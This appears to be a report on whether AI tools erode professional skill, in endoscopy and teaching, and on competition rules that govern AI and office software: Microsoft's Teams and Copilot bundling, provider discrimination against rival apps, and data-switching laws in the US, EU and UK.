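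The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

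That is a large drop in something that matters to patients, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been falling. After AI was introduced, doctors used it for only some patients, so the patients they examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI while others use it.

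*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
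| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain of skill. It could have missed a modest loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period, and the less experienced group had also gained many months of practice, which could hide a decline.

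Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their unassisted work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025).

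The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. An outage is more like the Polish situation because it interrupts regular use. The Polish study is therefore more relevant to how well a profession would cope with a day without AI, even though its design is weaker.

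### What AI puts in a lesson plan

For *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues used ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in August 2024 to write 310 lesson plans for the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They based their requests on ones that ten local history teachers said they would write, most of which were broad. They then sorted the plans' 2,230 activities by the thinking each required. About 90% involved lower-order thinking, such as recalling or explaining facts, and few had pupils analyse, judge or create anything. Only about 6% of the lessons included multicultural content.

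The study shows what a teacher could expect from a short request to AI in 2024, but it doesn't show that AI made lessons worse, because the researchers didn't analyze teachers' own plans in the same way. Earlier research they cite found that first-year teachers often set learning objectives at the lowest level, and that materials sold on the popular website Teachers Pay Teachers are often of low to moderate quality. For a teacher who would otherwise have bought a worksheet there, the AI material may have been no worse.

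The versions they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are also long out of date. Current models may well plan better lessons, especially if teachers ask for a debate or an investigation. But a better model wouldn't necessarily produce more varied lessons. If 500 teachers send it the same one-line request, their pupils could all get much the same debate.

### Trials with teachers

The clearest benefit in trials is saving time. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week randomised trial with 259 science teachers at 68 schools in England. Teachers who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31% less time on planning than the other group, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?*. Miller, in *Should we use AI to plan our lessons*, reports that the evaluators found no evidence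 that the quality of the two groups' resources differed.

A second English trial, in autumn 2025, tested Aila, a free planning assistant from Oak National Academy, with primary teachers at 86 schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation with Aila and 3.3 hours without it, a saving of roughly 49 minutes. Independent teachers judged the resources to be no worse. New teachers and those less confident in their subject benefited most.

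The time saving is a little puzzling, because teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week. Some of the difference may have another explanation, since teachers recorded their own hours in diaries and both groups could use other AI tools. But the low use makes dependence on Aila less of a worry. Teachers added it to their existing planning and used it less as the ten weeks went on.

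Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured what happened to pupils, which neither English trial did. Their study, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, released in June 2026, took place in a chain of private schools in Turkey. For ten weeks, some of the 193 teachers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant designed for the national curriculum, while the others taught as usual. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, identifies the underlying model as GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

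Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average exam results didn't change, but pupils of teachers who had been getting weaker results did worse and became less confident.

The researchers didn't watch lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't say what went wrong. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise AI's drafts while weaker ones use them unchanged, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. He also thinks teachers lose their personal voice, and that if everything is very uniform "it just becomes a bit more boring". Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compares one particular assistant with whatever teachers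 chose.

These results are compatible with the English ones, since a new teacher can save an hour on planning and still teach a duller lesson. None of the three trials tested whether teachers had become worse at planning. That would require taking the tool away afterwards and comparing their unaided plans with earlier ones, much as the Norwegian researchers did with endoscopists.

### What would change if every teacher used a different AI

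Teachers could lose skill and teach duller lessons even if each used a different, unrelated model. These problems come from leaving work to AI, so adding a second supplier would not prevent them. Schools would have to change how teachers use the tools, for example by having them plan some lessons without AI.

When one teacher's AI makes a mistake, it will get past a colleague who checks the answer with another AI only if that AI makes the same mistake. Using different suppliers makes this less likely, though by less than one might expect from the number of brands on the market. An AI that favors its supplier's own services can tie a single district to that supplier. If most programmers use the same model, this preference can also draw customers away from competing services.

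Lost skill would also make shared errors harder to catch. Suppose each of the 1,000 teachers reads the AI's marking before accepting it and has a 75% chance of noticing the marking error, so about 750 notice. If that chance fell by a fifth, roughly the relative drop among the Polish endoscopists, about 600 would notice. The wrong mark would then stand in 400 classes instead of 250, but hundreds of teachers could still report it. If the supplier reads the reports, any one of them could get the mistake corrected for everybody.

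## Microsoft's bundling of Teams and Copilot

Microsoft deliberately put Teams, its workplace chat and video meeting program, into its office software, whereas an AI coding agent may favour its own company's services without anyone having planned it. Microsoft's decision led to the fullest competition-law record on bundled work software. The European Commission took five years to resolve a complaint from Slack, a rival chat program. Britain's regulator is now investigating Microsoft's office software too, and is asking about Copilot, the company's AI assistant, while many customers are still choosing an assistant.

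### How a bundle can cut prices and shut out a rival

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Microsoft charges €20 per user each month for its office suite. A customer values an independent chat app at €8 and Teams at €6. The independent app costs €3 to supply and sells for €5, while Teams costs Microsoft €1 to supply and sells for €4. The customer buys the suite and the independent app for a total of €25, because the independent app leaves her €3 better off, compared with €2 for Teams.

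Microsoft then stops selling the two products separately and offers the suite with Teams for €21. The customer could still add the independent app, but she needs only one chat program, so the app is now worth only €2 to her, the amount by which she prefers it to Teams. Its maker can't profitably sell it at that price because it costs €3 to supply. The customer takes the bundle. She pays €4 less than before and gets a chat program she values €2 less, so she comes out €2 ahead. Microsoft breaks even on the change, and the rival loses a sale even though she prefers its product.

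The danger is that the rival gives up or stops investing, and Microsoft later raises the price of the bundle to €25. The customer then pays what she paid at the start for a program she likes less, and the years of messages she has in Teams by then make it harder to switch. Without this danger, a regulator would have little to object to.

A regulator can require Microsoft to sell the suite without Teams as well, but the discount matters. The most the rival can charge this customer is €2 plus whatever she saves by refusing Teams:

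| Discount for refusing Teams | Most the rival can charge | Rival's profit per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2 | −€1 |
| €1 | €3 | €0 |
| €2 | €4 | €1 |
| €4 | €6 | €3 |

Companies also have good reasons to bundle. One bill and one login reduce what Farrell and Klemperer call shopping costs, and programs from one maker may work better together. Word processors now include spelling checkers, which companies once sold separately, and few people would want to go back to buying them that way. A strong product can survive a rival's bundle. Zoom grew enormously during the pandemic, when Teams was already part of Microsoft's suites, because many people liked Zoom enough to use it anyway.

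### Teams in Europe

Microsoft launched Teams in 2017 and included it in its office subscriptions at no extra charge. In 2020, Slack complained to the European Commission about the bundling, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Slack complains to the Commission |
| July 2021 | The software company Salesforce completes its purchase of Slack |
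| July 2023 | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| October 2023 | Microsoft begins selling suites without Teams in Europe |
| April 2024 | Microsoft extends this to the rest of the world |
| June 2024 | The Commission sends Microsoft its formal objections |
| September 2025 | The Commission accepts Microsoft's commitments and closes the case |

In 2023, Microsoft took €2 a month off its main business suites for European customers who didn't want Teams, and charged €5 a month for Teams alone. A company that dropped Teams therefore saved less than half of what Teams cost on its own. In the invented example, a €2 discount is enough to keep the rival in business, but at a lower price than it charged before the bundle.

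The Commission thought these changes weren't enough. Its preliminary view was that Microsoft dominated the supply of online office software to businesses and had tied Teams to that software since at least April 2019. Customers had no choice about receiving Teams, which gave it a distribution advantage. The Commission also thought that limits on how well rival programs worked with Microsoft's software may have increased that advantage.

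Microsoft offered commitments, and the Commission asked competitors and customers what they thought of them. After hearing the replies, Microsoft increased the price difference for some suites by 50%. The final commitments have four main parts:

- Price: suites without Teams cost between €1 and €8 a month less than the matching suites with it.
- Existing customers: they can move to a suite without Teams, even during a contract.
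- Interoperability: rival chat and meeting programs can work with certain Microsoft products, and their makers can build the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint into their own services.
- Data export: European customers can take their Teams messages out for use in a competing program.

Microsoft's commitments on interoperability and data export last ten years, until 2035, and the others last seven. The Commission did not fine Microsoft or find that it had broken the law, but it can fine the company for breaking these commitments.

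An organisation with 1,000 users saved €24,000 a year by refusing Teams at the old €2 discount. An €8 discount would save it €96,000, which could pay for much or all of a rival program, while a €1 discount would save only €12,000. The remedy's strength therefore depends a good deal on which suite a customer buys.

### Whether the remedy came in time

There seems to be no public count of organisations that have dropped Teams since the change, and no published study of whether Slack or other rivals gained. Even a rise in Slack's use would be hard to interpret, because Salesforce has sold it alongside its own products since 2021.

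The timing makes a large gain unlikely. Microsoft counted 75 million daily users of Teams in April 2020 and 145 million a year later. The pandemic caused much of that growth, and some would have happened without the bundle. But millions of people learned Teams and filled it with meetings, files and conversations while the Commission was still considering the complaint. A company already using Teams would have found it much harder to switch to Slack in 2025 than to choose Slack in 2020.

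The remedy therefore came too late to restore the competition Slack had complained about losing. It may still help companies that sell new products. The maker of an AI meeting assistant, for example, could compete more easily if its chat service can open Word files and receive a customer's old messages. The ten-year duties are probably more useful to such a company than the discount, because a cheaper suite doesn't help a customer who can't move her work to another service.

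### Britain's investigation of Microsoft

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is using a newer law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which doesn't require it to prove misconduct first. Under the Act, the CMA can designate a powerful digital firm as having strategic market status and then set conduct rules for it. The CMA opened the case on 14 May 2026, and its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) described designation as a step that makes interventions possible.

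On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in five activities: personal computer operating systems, office suites, security software, server operating systems, and relational databases (software that stores information in linked tables). The CMA had explained in its *Investigation Notice* that it might treat such activities as one because organisations combine them to create the environment in which their staff work. More than one million British businesses and public bodies use these products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026).

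The CMA found that Microsoft has a "strong position" in each area it examined and attributed this to "the barriers customers face when switching" (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). These barriers include commercial practices and the advantages of software that works together (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The second barrier is awkward for a regulator because the compatibility customers like also helps keep them from leaving.

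These findings concern Microsoft's market position. The CMA has not yet decided whether bundling harms customers or whether Copilot has an unfair advantage. It plans to gather more evidence on whether including a feature in Microsoft's package discourages customers from buying an alternative, and whether other AI suppliers can compete with Copilot on a "level playing field". When the investigation began, the CMA also asked businesses whether default settings limited their choices.

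### Copilot and its rivals

An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained to the CMA that Microsoft includes Copilot Chat in many business licences at no extra charge. The provider cited the research firm Gartner's estimate that Microsoft 365, Microsoft's subscription suite, has 77% of the market for online business office software. Customers with these licences save nothing by declining Copilot Chat, so a rival assistant can charge only for being better than it, as in the first row of the table.

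An assistant also needs to read a customer's work. Suppose a school asks for letters to the parents of pupils who have missed more than ten days. The assistant has to find the attendance spreadsheet, check earlier emails and save the drafts where the office staff will see them. Copilot is built into the programs that hold this material, but a rival has to reach it through an interface Microsoft controls. If the interface is slow or leaves out some emails, the rival may write worse letters even if its model is better.

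*Getting down to business*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists unequal access to such interfaces among the issues in the case, along with technical tying, which means designing products so that customers have to use them together. An anonymous enterprise software provider told the CMA that Microsoft had used its office software to capture neighbouring products and was moving into AI in the same way. Both anonymous companies' accounts are allegations, and both companies would benefit from restrictions on Microsoft. But regulators can test the complaint about access fairly directly by giving Copilot and a rival the same task and comparing which files each can open.

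Microsoft disagrees with the proposal. A spokesperson told reporters that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable" and that customers can use competing services alongside them. ChatGPT for Teachers can connect to Microsoft 365, so Microsoft doesn't shut out rival assistants entirely, but that connection doesn't show whether ChatGPT gets the same access as Copilot.

In its June submission, Microsoft (2026) said it works in a "vigorously competitive environment". It later argued that the CMA's scope was too broad and that commercial success isn't evidence of entrenched power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

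The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also opposes designation. Its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) argues that Microsoft doesn't have substantial power in AI assistants and that intervention could discourage practices that help competition. ITIF seems right about Microsoft's position in AI assistants, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are all strong competitors. But the CMA doesn't need to show that Copilot dominates its market, because its concern is that Microsoft's power in office software could determine which assistant people use at work, even if they would choose another at home. Zou found that most people with a paid Copilot plan got it from an employer or school, which is some reason to take this concern seriously.

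ITIF's second point is stronger. If drafting help turns out to be like the spelling checker, requiring Microsoft to sell it separately would inconvenience customers for little benefit. A rule giving rivals equal access to a customer's files carries less of this risk, since people who like Copilot could keep it where it is.

The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (2026), an industry group, wants rules on unbundling and argues that delay locks in more customers. Google also supports designation and cited the Teams commitments as a precedent for prompt intervention, although that case took five years. Google sells a competing office suite and turned on Gemini by default in many schools' Classroom pages, so it may support this kind of rule only when it applies to Microsoft.

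### What has to happen before a rule binds Microsoft

The CMA published responses to its proposal on 2 December and must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). If it designates Microsoft, the CMA would still have to propose a specific conduct requirement, consult on it and impose it before Microsoft had to change anything.

The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) ends with the designation decision, but Google's case gives some idea of how soon conduct requirements might follow. The CMA designated Google for its search engine in October 2025 and imposed three conduct requirements in June 2026, about eight months later. At that pace, the first requirement for Microsoft would arrive in October 2027, 17 months after the investigation opened, compared with the 62 months Slack waited for the Teams commitments.

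The rules that matter most for bundling could take longer. *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* records that the CMA was still consulting on a user-choice requirement for Google in September 2026. The list of possible topics for Microsoft is also long, and includes AI, communication apps, security software and the licence terms for running Microsoft's software on rival clouds. A school or business choosing an assistant in 2027 can't count on a British rule to keep other options available.

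### Charging more for a bundle with Copilot

The British investigation concerns competition for business customers. Household subscribers complain instead that Microsoft added Copilot to their office plans and raised the price. Their complaint falls under consumer law, under which a company can be liable for misleading customers even if no rival was harmed.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it had presented price increases for Microsoft 365. The annual price had risen from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they saw this option only after they had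 started to cancel. Microsoft apologised that November and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan.

Microsoft raised the price of the Personal plan in Britain from £59.99 to £84.99 a year. The CMA also enforces consumer law, but its investigation of business software won't settle whether Microsoft treated household subscribers fairly.

The price rises show that adding AI can make a bundle more expensive. An extra Teams user costs Microsoft little, but every Copilot answer uses computing power, so Microsoft's costs rise with use. A supplier that bundles an AI assistant can limit use, charge everyone more or accept a loss while it wins customers. If it charges everyone more, subscribers who never open the assistant lose out unless they can easily find a plan without it.

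### Worse service at the same price

An AI company can also disadvantage a rival without changing its prices. The company that supplies the model behind a lesson planner may offer a competing product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Teachers. That supplier could let its own product answer faster, handle longer documents or get new features first.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models when this would pay. One provider rents its AI model to several identical rivals and runs its own app. It chooses the price of access and the quality of service first. The rivals then decide whether to enter the market, and those that do decide how much effort to put into their apps. Customers weigh each app's quality against its price, and the quality is:

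Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the quality of the AI service an app receives, from 0 to 1, e is the effort its developer puts in, and α is the share of the app's quality that depends on the AI service. If α is 0.9, even a very good developer can do little to make up for slow or limited access to the model.

By giving rivals worse service, the provider wins some of their customers but loses access fees from rivals that leave. In the model it gives its own app better service if

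αm·s₁(1 − s₁ + s₂) > pρη/q

The left side is what the provider gains from winning customers, where m is its own app's profit margin, s₁ is that app's market share, and s₂ is each rival's share. The right side is the revenue the provider puts at risk, where p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival enters, and η measures how strongly rivals respond to a change in service.

The following values, which are not Besanson's, illustrate the condition. Let α be 0.6, m 1.67, s₁ 0.4 and s₂ 0.1, which makes the left side 0.28. If p is 0.22, ρ is 0.75, η is 0.8 and rivals receive service of 0.6, the right side is 0.22, so the provider gains by discriminating. The gap in service equals the difference between the two sides divided by γ, which measures how quickly the cost of good service rises. With γ at 0.3, the gap is 0.2, so the provider gives its own app service of 0.8. If rivals responded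 twice as strongly to bad service, the right side would rise to 0.44 at the same quality, and the provider would lose by discriminating.

Worse service also discourages rivals from improving their apps, because extra effort wins them fewer customers. Teachers may not see the cause. If a lesson-planning app takes 20 seconds to answer and ChatGPT takes five, a teacher is likely to blame the slower app.

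In the model, a provider that earns less from each rival has less to lose by driving rivals away, so a lower access fee widens the gap in service. A regulator that capped the fee could therefore make things worse unless it also checked the quality of the service.

#### How far the model applies

The model's most important simplification is that it has only one provider. By April 2026, businesses could rent models from at least three major companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Besanson points out that many businesses also use routing software, which sends each request to whichever provider the customer prefers. A lesson-planning company with such software could move its traffic to Gemini the day ChatGPT's models slowed down. OpenAI would then lose fees quickly and have much less reason to discriminate.

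Routing helps less if developers have built an app around one AI model's quirks. Besanson argues that the theoretical model applies best in these cases, where customers depend on one provider even though the wider market has several.

A provider that runs a popular assistant can also steer users towards its own tools when they ask for something a partner could do. For example, if a teacher asks Claude to adapt a worksheet, Claude could use Anthropic's own skill or call Diffit's connector. Besanson treats this separately from slow service, because a specialist that never receives a request can't measure how well the assistant served it.

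The third method is to keep the best model for selected partners. Besanson added this method after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public in April 2026 and restricted access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Routing software can't solve this problem if no other company offers a comparable model. A provider can have a real safety reason to restrict a powerful model, but the restriction can also help its own products, so outsiders may struggle to tell which motive led to it.

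Besanson used public data and rough assumptions to apply the model to four companies. In this analysis, Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to disadvantage rivals. Microsoft had reduced its ability to steer users in March 2026 by adopting models from several companies. Anthropic's risk was low in consumer products but higher in programming, where Claude Code competes with tools that run on Anthropic's models.

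These results describe incentives and aren't evidence that any of the four has slowed a rival down. A better test would be to send identical requests through a provider's own app and through the access it sells to rivals, and compare the speed and quality of the answers over several months. A company that rents a model could start by recording the model's response times, so it has evidence to show a regulator if they get worse after the provider launches a competing product.

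## Rules on data exchange and switching suppliers

Under Microsoft's Teams commitments, a European company can take its old messages to a rival chat program, but it still has to rebuild its channels, permissions and links to other software. Laws meant to make switching easier often help customers move their data but not the setup their work depends on. The United States banned blocking the exchange of health records in 2016. The EU's Data Act, which has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, does more for customers who want to leave.

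### Export, live exchange and replacement

Suppose the history teacher likes her AI workspace but wants to use another company's essay grader. What she can do depends on what the workspace allows:

- Export: she downloads the essays as files and uploads them to the new grader. She has to repeat this for every set of essays.
- Live exchange: the new grader collects each essay from the workspace as it arrives and sends the mark back.
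- Replacement: the new grader takes the old one's place. Friday's messages to parents use the new marks without anyone rebuilding the task.

Export needs little more than a readable file. Live exchange needs both companies to keep a connection working and agree on who may use it. Replacement also requires the rest of the workspace to handle a rival's marks exactly as it handles its own. Lawmakers have mostly required export and live exchange, which are easier to define and check.

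### The ban on blocking health records

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking". Reed Smith's *HHS announces crackdown on health data blocking* defines this as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires it or it fits one of nine exceptions. The exceptions cover matters such as privacy, security and reasonable fees. The ban applies to doctors and hospitals, networks that exchange records, and companies that make certified record systems. Nearly every American hospital uses a certified system, partly because Medicare's payment rules reward it.

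Federal rules under the Act also required these companies to offer, by the end of 2022, an interface based on FHIR, a standard way for one program to request specific data from another, such as a patient's list of medicines. The interface only has to let outside apps read records, not write to them. By the end of 2023, the companies also had to let a hospital export everything the system held on one patient, or on all patients if the hospital was changing supplier. Each company can choose its own format for that export as long as it publishes a description.

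A developer or network that blocks information can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *Information Blocking*, a page from the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG). The department can also ban a developer from the certification programme, which would be worse for most developers than the fine. Developers have faced fines since September 2023, and hospitals and doctors have risked lower Medicare payments since mid-2024, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

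For years the government didn't use these powers. Mondaq's *The wait is over* counts nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026 and no enforcement since 2021. The health department announced a crackdown in September 2025 (HHS, 2025). In February 2026, Thomas Keane, the official in charge, said there had been no enforcement actions since Congress passed the Act, according to Spencer Fane's *Information blocking enforcement on the horizon*. He added that his office was now sending developers notices of potential nonconformity, which start an investigation. These first warnings came more than nine years after the ban became law.

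### More exchange, and a bigger Epic

The health department's technology office found that in 2023, 70% of hospitals could find, send, receive and integrate patient records at least sometimes, up from 46% in 2018. Only 43% did all four routinely. About 71% said outside information was routinely available when they treated a patient, but 42% said their clinicians often used it. A doctor with ten minutes for a visit may not open a 60-page record from another hospital, even if it arrives instantly.

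The law deserves some of the credit, but it's hard to say how much, because hospitals had been joining exchange networks before the rules took effect and there was no comparison group of hospitals outside the law. The ban may have had an effect even without penalties, since a developer's lawyers may have advised it to open an interface as a precaution.

Hospitals also change suppliers, mostly to Epic, the largest maker of hospital record systems. KLAS Research, which tracks the market, found that Epic gained a net 176 hospitals in 2024, while its main rival, Oracle Health, lost 74. By the end of that year Epic had about 42% of American acute-care hospitals and 55% of their beds. So hospitals aren't completely locked in, but easier data exchange hasn't stopped the market from concentrating.

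The Cures Act may even have helped Epic, since a hospital that can get its records out of an older system can move to the market leader more easily. Hospitals also switch to Epic for reasons that no export rule would change. Many prefer its product, some want the same system as their neighbours, and others switch because a larger hospital group has bought them. No study seems to separate these causes from the effect of the Cures Act.

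### Who controls the doctor's screen

Epic's disputes are partly about which companies may collect records. Particle Health, which gathers patients' records for other businesses, sued Epic in September 2024, accusing it of using its control of hospital records to keep Particle out of the market for software that gives insurers access to those records. Epic had cut off some of Particle's customers, saying they had requested records for treatment but were using them for other purposes. A year after Particle sued, a federal judge in New York let part of the case go ahead, including monopolisation claims. Texas also sued Epic for monopolisation in December 2025. Epic denies wrongdoing in both cases.

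AI tools for clinicians are a better test of whether letting data move freely also makes it easier to move the work to another supplier. In August 2025 Epic announced Art, an assistant for clinicians, and a tool built with Microsoft's technology that listens to a visit and drafts the notes. Companies such as Abridge were already selling note-writing tools to hospitals that use Epic.

When a doctor sees a patient, a tool from one of Epic's rivals can read the patient's list of medicines through the required standard interface, listen to the visit and write a note as good as Epic's. The doctor then needs the note in the right part of the record, a prescription waiting for approval and a billing code attached. All of that means writing to Epic's system, and the required interface covers only reading. Epic offers deeper connections that rivals use to compete, but it has considerable influence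 over what those connections can do and how soon new ones appear.

Data can move fairly freely between suppliers while the workflow stays with one of them. A hospital can replace its note-writing tool far more easily than the record system in which doctors spend the day, and the record system's supplier can make its own assistant quicker to open than a rival's. This advantage doesn't show that Epic, which makes record systems, has treated rivals unfairly. A tool built into the record may also be safer, because the doctor has less to copy by hand.

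Schools that use a workspace with access to plans, marks and messages are in a similar position. If a law required the workspace only to let rival grading tools read essays, teachers would still have to copy the marks back into the workspace themselves.

### Leaving a cloud supplier in Europe

The EU Data Act applies to "data processing services", which broadly means cloud computing. It covers rented servers and storage, and many programs that run online. The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets out a timetable that every contract has to include. If a European school gave notice on 1 March, the dates would be:

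| Stage | Limit in the Act | Date for the school |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No more than two months | Ends by 1 May |
| Move to the new supplier | 30 days | Ends by 31 May |
| Move, if 30 days is technically unfeasible | No more than seven months | Ends by 1 December |
| Collection of remaining data | At least 30 more days | Open until 30 June, or 31 December after a long move |

The old supplier must keep the service running during the move and give reasonable help. If it needs more than 30 days, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request. The customer can extend the move once, for as long as it considers appropriate, so a school could delay the final change until the summer holidays. This is more generous than Anthropic's American school contract, which gives a departing district 30 days to ask for its data.

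Contracts must also list every category of data the customer can take. Suppliers can leave out data about the internal workings of their service to protect trade secrets, but not if that would impede or delay the switch. Customers have the right to move their data even if they only used a free offer. Where relevant, suppliers must tell customers which services are very complex or costly to leave. A district would find that information most useful before it signs.

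From 12 January 2027, suppliers can't charge anything for the switch itself. Until then, they can charge only what it costs them. These limits matter to a company that stores enormous files in the cloud, but much less to teachers. In the earlier example, switching cost a district $400 a teacher, all of it in staff time, so a ban on supplier charges would save nothing. A common format that cut the work by three-quarters would save $300 a teacher.

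#### Raw computing and finished software

The Act's strongest duty applies to companies that rent out raw computing, such as servers and networks. They must take all reasonable measures to help a customer who switches reach "functional equivalence", meaning that the customer's programs give comparable results with the new supplier. This comes close to requiring that the new service can replace the old one, which is realistic because rented servers do much the same job.

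Software suppliers have lighter duties. They must give customers and the new supplier free, open interfaces, and must follow common European standards once these exist. Until then, they must export the data in a structured, machine-readable format if the customer asks. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data*, the Commission's guidance doesn't require the old supplier to rebuild the service in the new supplier's system.

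The difference is sensible, because no law could make two graders give the same essay the same mark. But it gives users the least protection where an AI workspace makes them most dependent. A teacher would have a right to her files and instructions, but not to a new assistant that behaves like the old one.

Enforcement has been slow to start in Europe too. The law firm Taylor Wessing found "patchy customer awareness" of the switching rules and saw no immediate sign that national regulators were preparing to enforce them. A school that wants to use the rules will probably have to raise them itself.

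#### Amendments under negotiation

The switching rules haven't changed since they took effect, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecasts that the European Parliament will settle its own position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the member states have to negotiate. The Omnibus's separate changes to the EU's AI Act have been in force since July.

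Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the Council's draft as it stood in July. Small and medium-sized software suppliers, and some slightly larger ones, would be exempt from most switching duties under contracts they signed by 12 September 2025. The same exemption would cover suppliers of services heavily adapted to one customer. The ban on switching charges would still apply to both groups.

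The exemption would spare small companies some expensive work until their existing contracts ended, but small companies are also more likely to fail. A school with an older contract for a specialist planning tool would have weaker rights against a supplier it might need to leave quickly.

The draft also explicitly allows suppliers to charge proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Suppose a school with 100 teachers pays €60 a teacher each year and leaves with two years to run. It would pay nothing for the switch itself, but a penalty of a quarter of the remaining fees would cost it €3,000. Greenberg Traurig points out that lawmakers haven't settled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only insist on moving its data.

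#### Whether an AI workspace is covered

The Act doesn't mention AI workspaces. It defines a data processing service as on-demand access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, applies this definition to AI products. A business that rents a model and pays for each request is in effect buying computing power, so the Act probably covers that service. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary consumer chatbot, because the user is paying for answers. The Commission used similar reasoning in January 2026, when it gave music streaming as an example of a service outside the definition because the customer is paying for music.

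A workspace for organisations falls somewhere between. Gauci thinks the case for coverage is stronger when the customer can manage accounts, set how long the service keeps data, or run specially trained models. The district version of Claude for Teachers has some of these controls, but it's sold only in the United States. A European school using a similar product could reasonably argue that the product is covered, but it couldn't be certain, because the Commission's guidance isn't binding and the final decision rests with the EU's Court of Justice.

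If the Act does cover a workspace, a school should be able to take its saved chats. Gauci sees no way under the Act to obtain model weights or model outputs "as such", but the Act's definition for switching includes output data generated by the customer's own use. Memory is less certain, because a supplier could release the facts a teacher typed in but withhold the profile its system built from them, claiming it as a trade secret. A careful school would therefore name memory in its contract.

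### Cheaper moves between clouds in Britain

Britain has negotiated with cloud suppliers instead of passing a switching law. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, the country's two largest, each receive up to 40% of customers' spending. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026) lists changes the two companies made or promised after talks with the regulator. Many concern egress fees, which suppliers charge for moving data out of their cloud.

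| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Free transfers for a customer who is switching | 180 days, up from 90 | 180 days, up from 60 |
| Transfers while using two clouds together | At cost | At cost, now also on its premium network |
| Direct links announced in March | Google first, then Microsoft | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 |
| Requests from rivals for better connections | Existing routes | New process within six months |

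Customers can now also get free transfers from either company when they move a single service, not only when they leave entirely. Both companies promised to extend relevant European standards to British customers once these exist, so Britain may gain from the Data Act even though it did not pass the law.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their switching fees and started linking their data centres to rivals'. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) lists links to Google and Oracle, with a Microsoft link in public preview. The CMA said the companies still had more to do. It wants customers to be able to manage logins and access across clouds more easily, and to move systems without extra obstacles.

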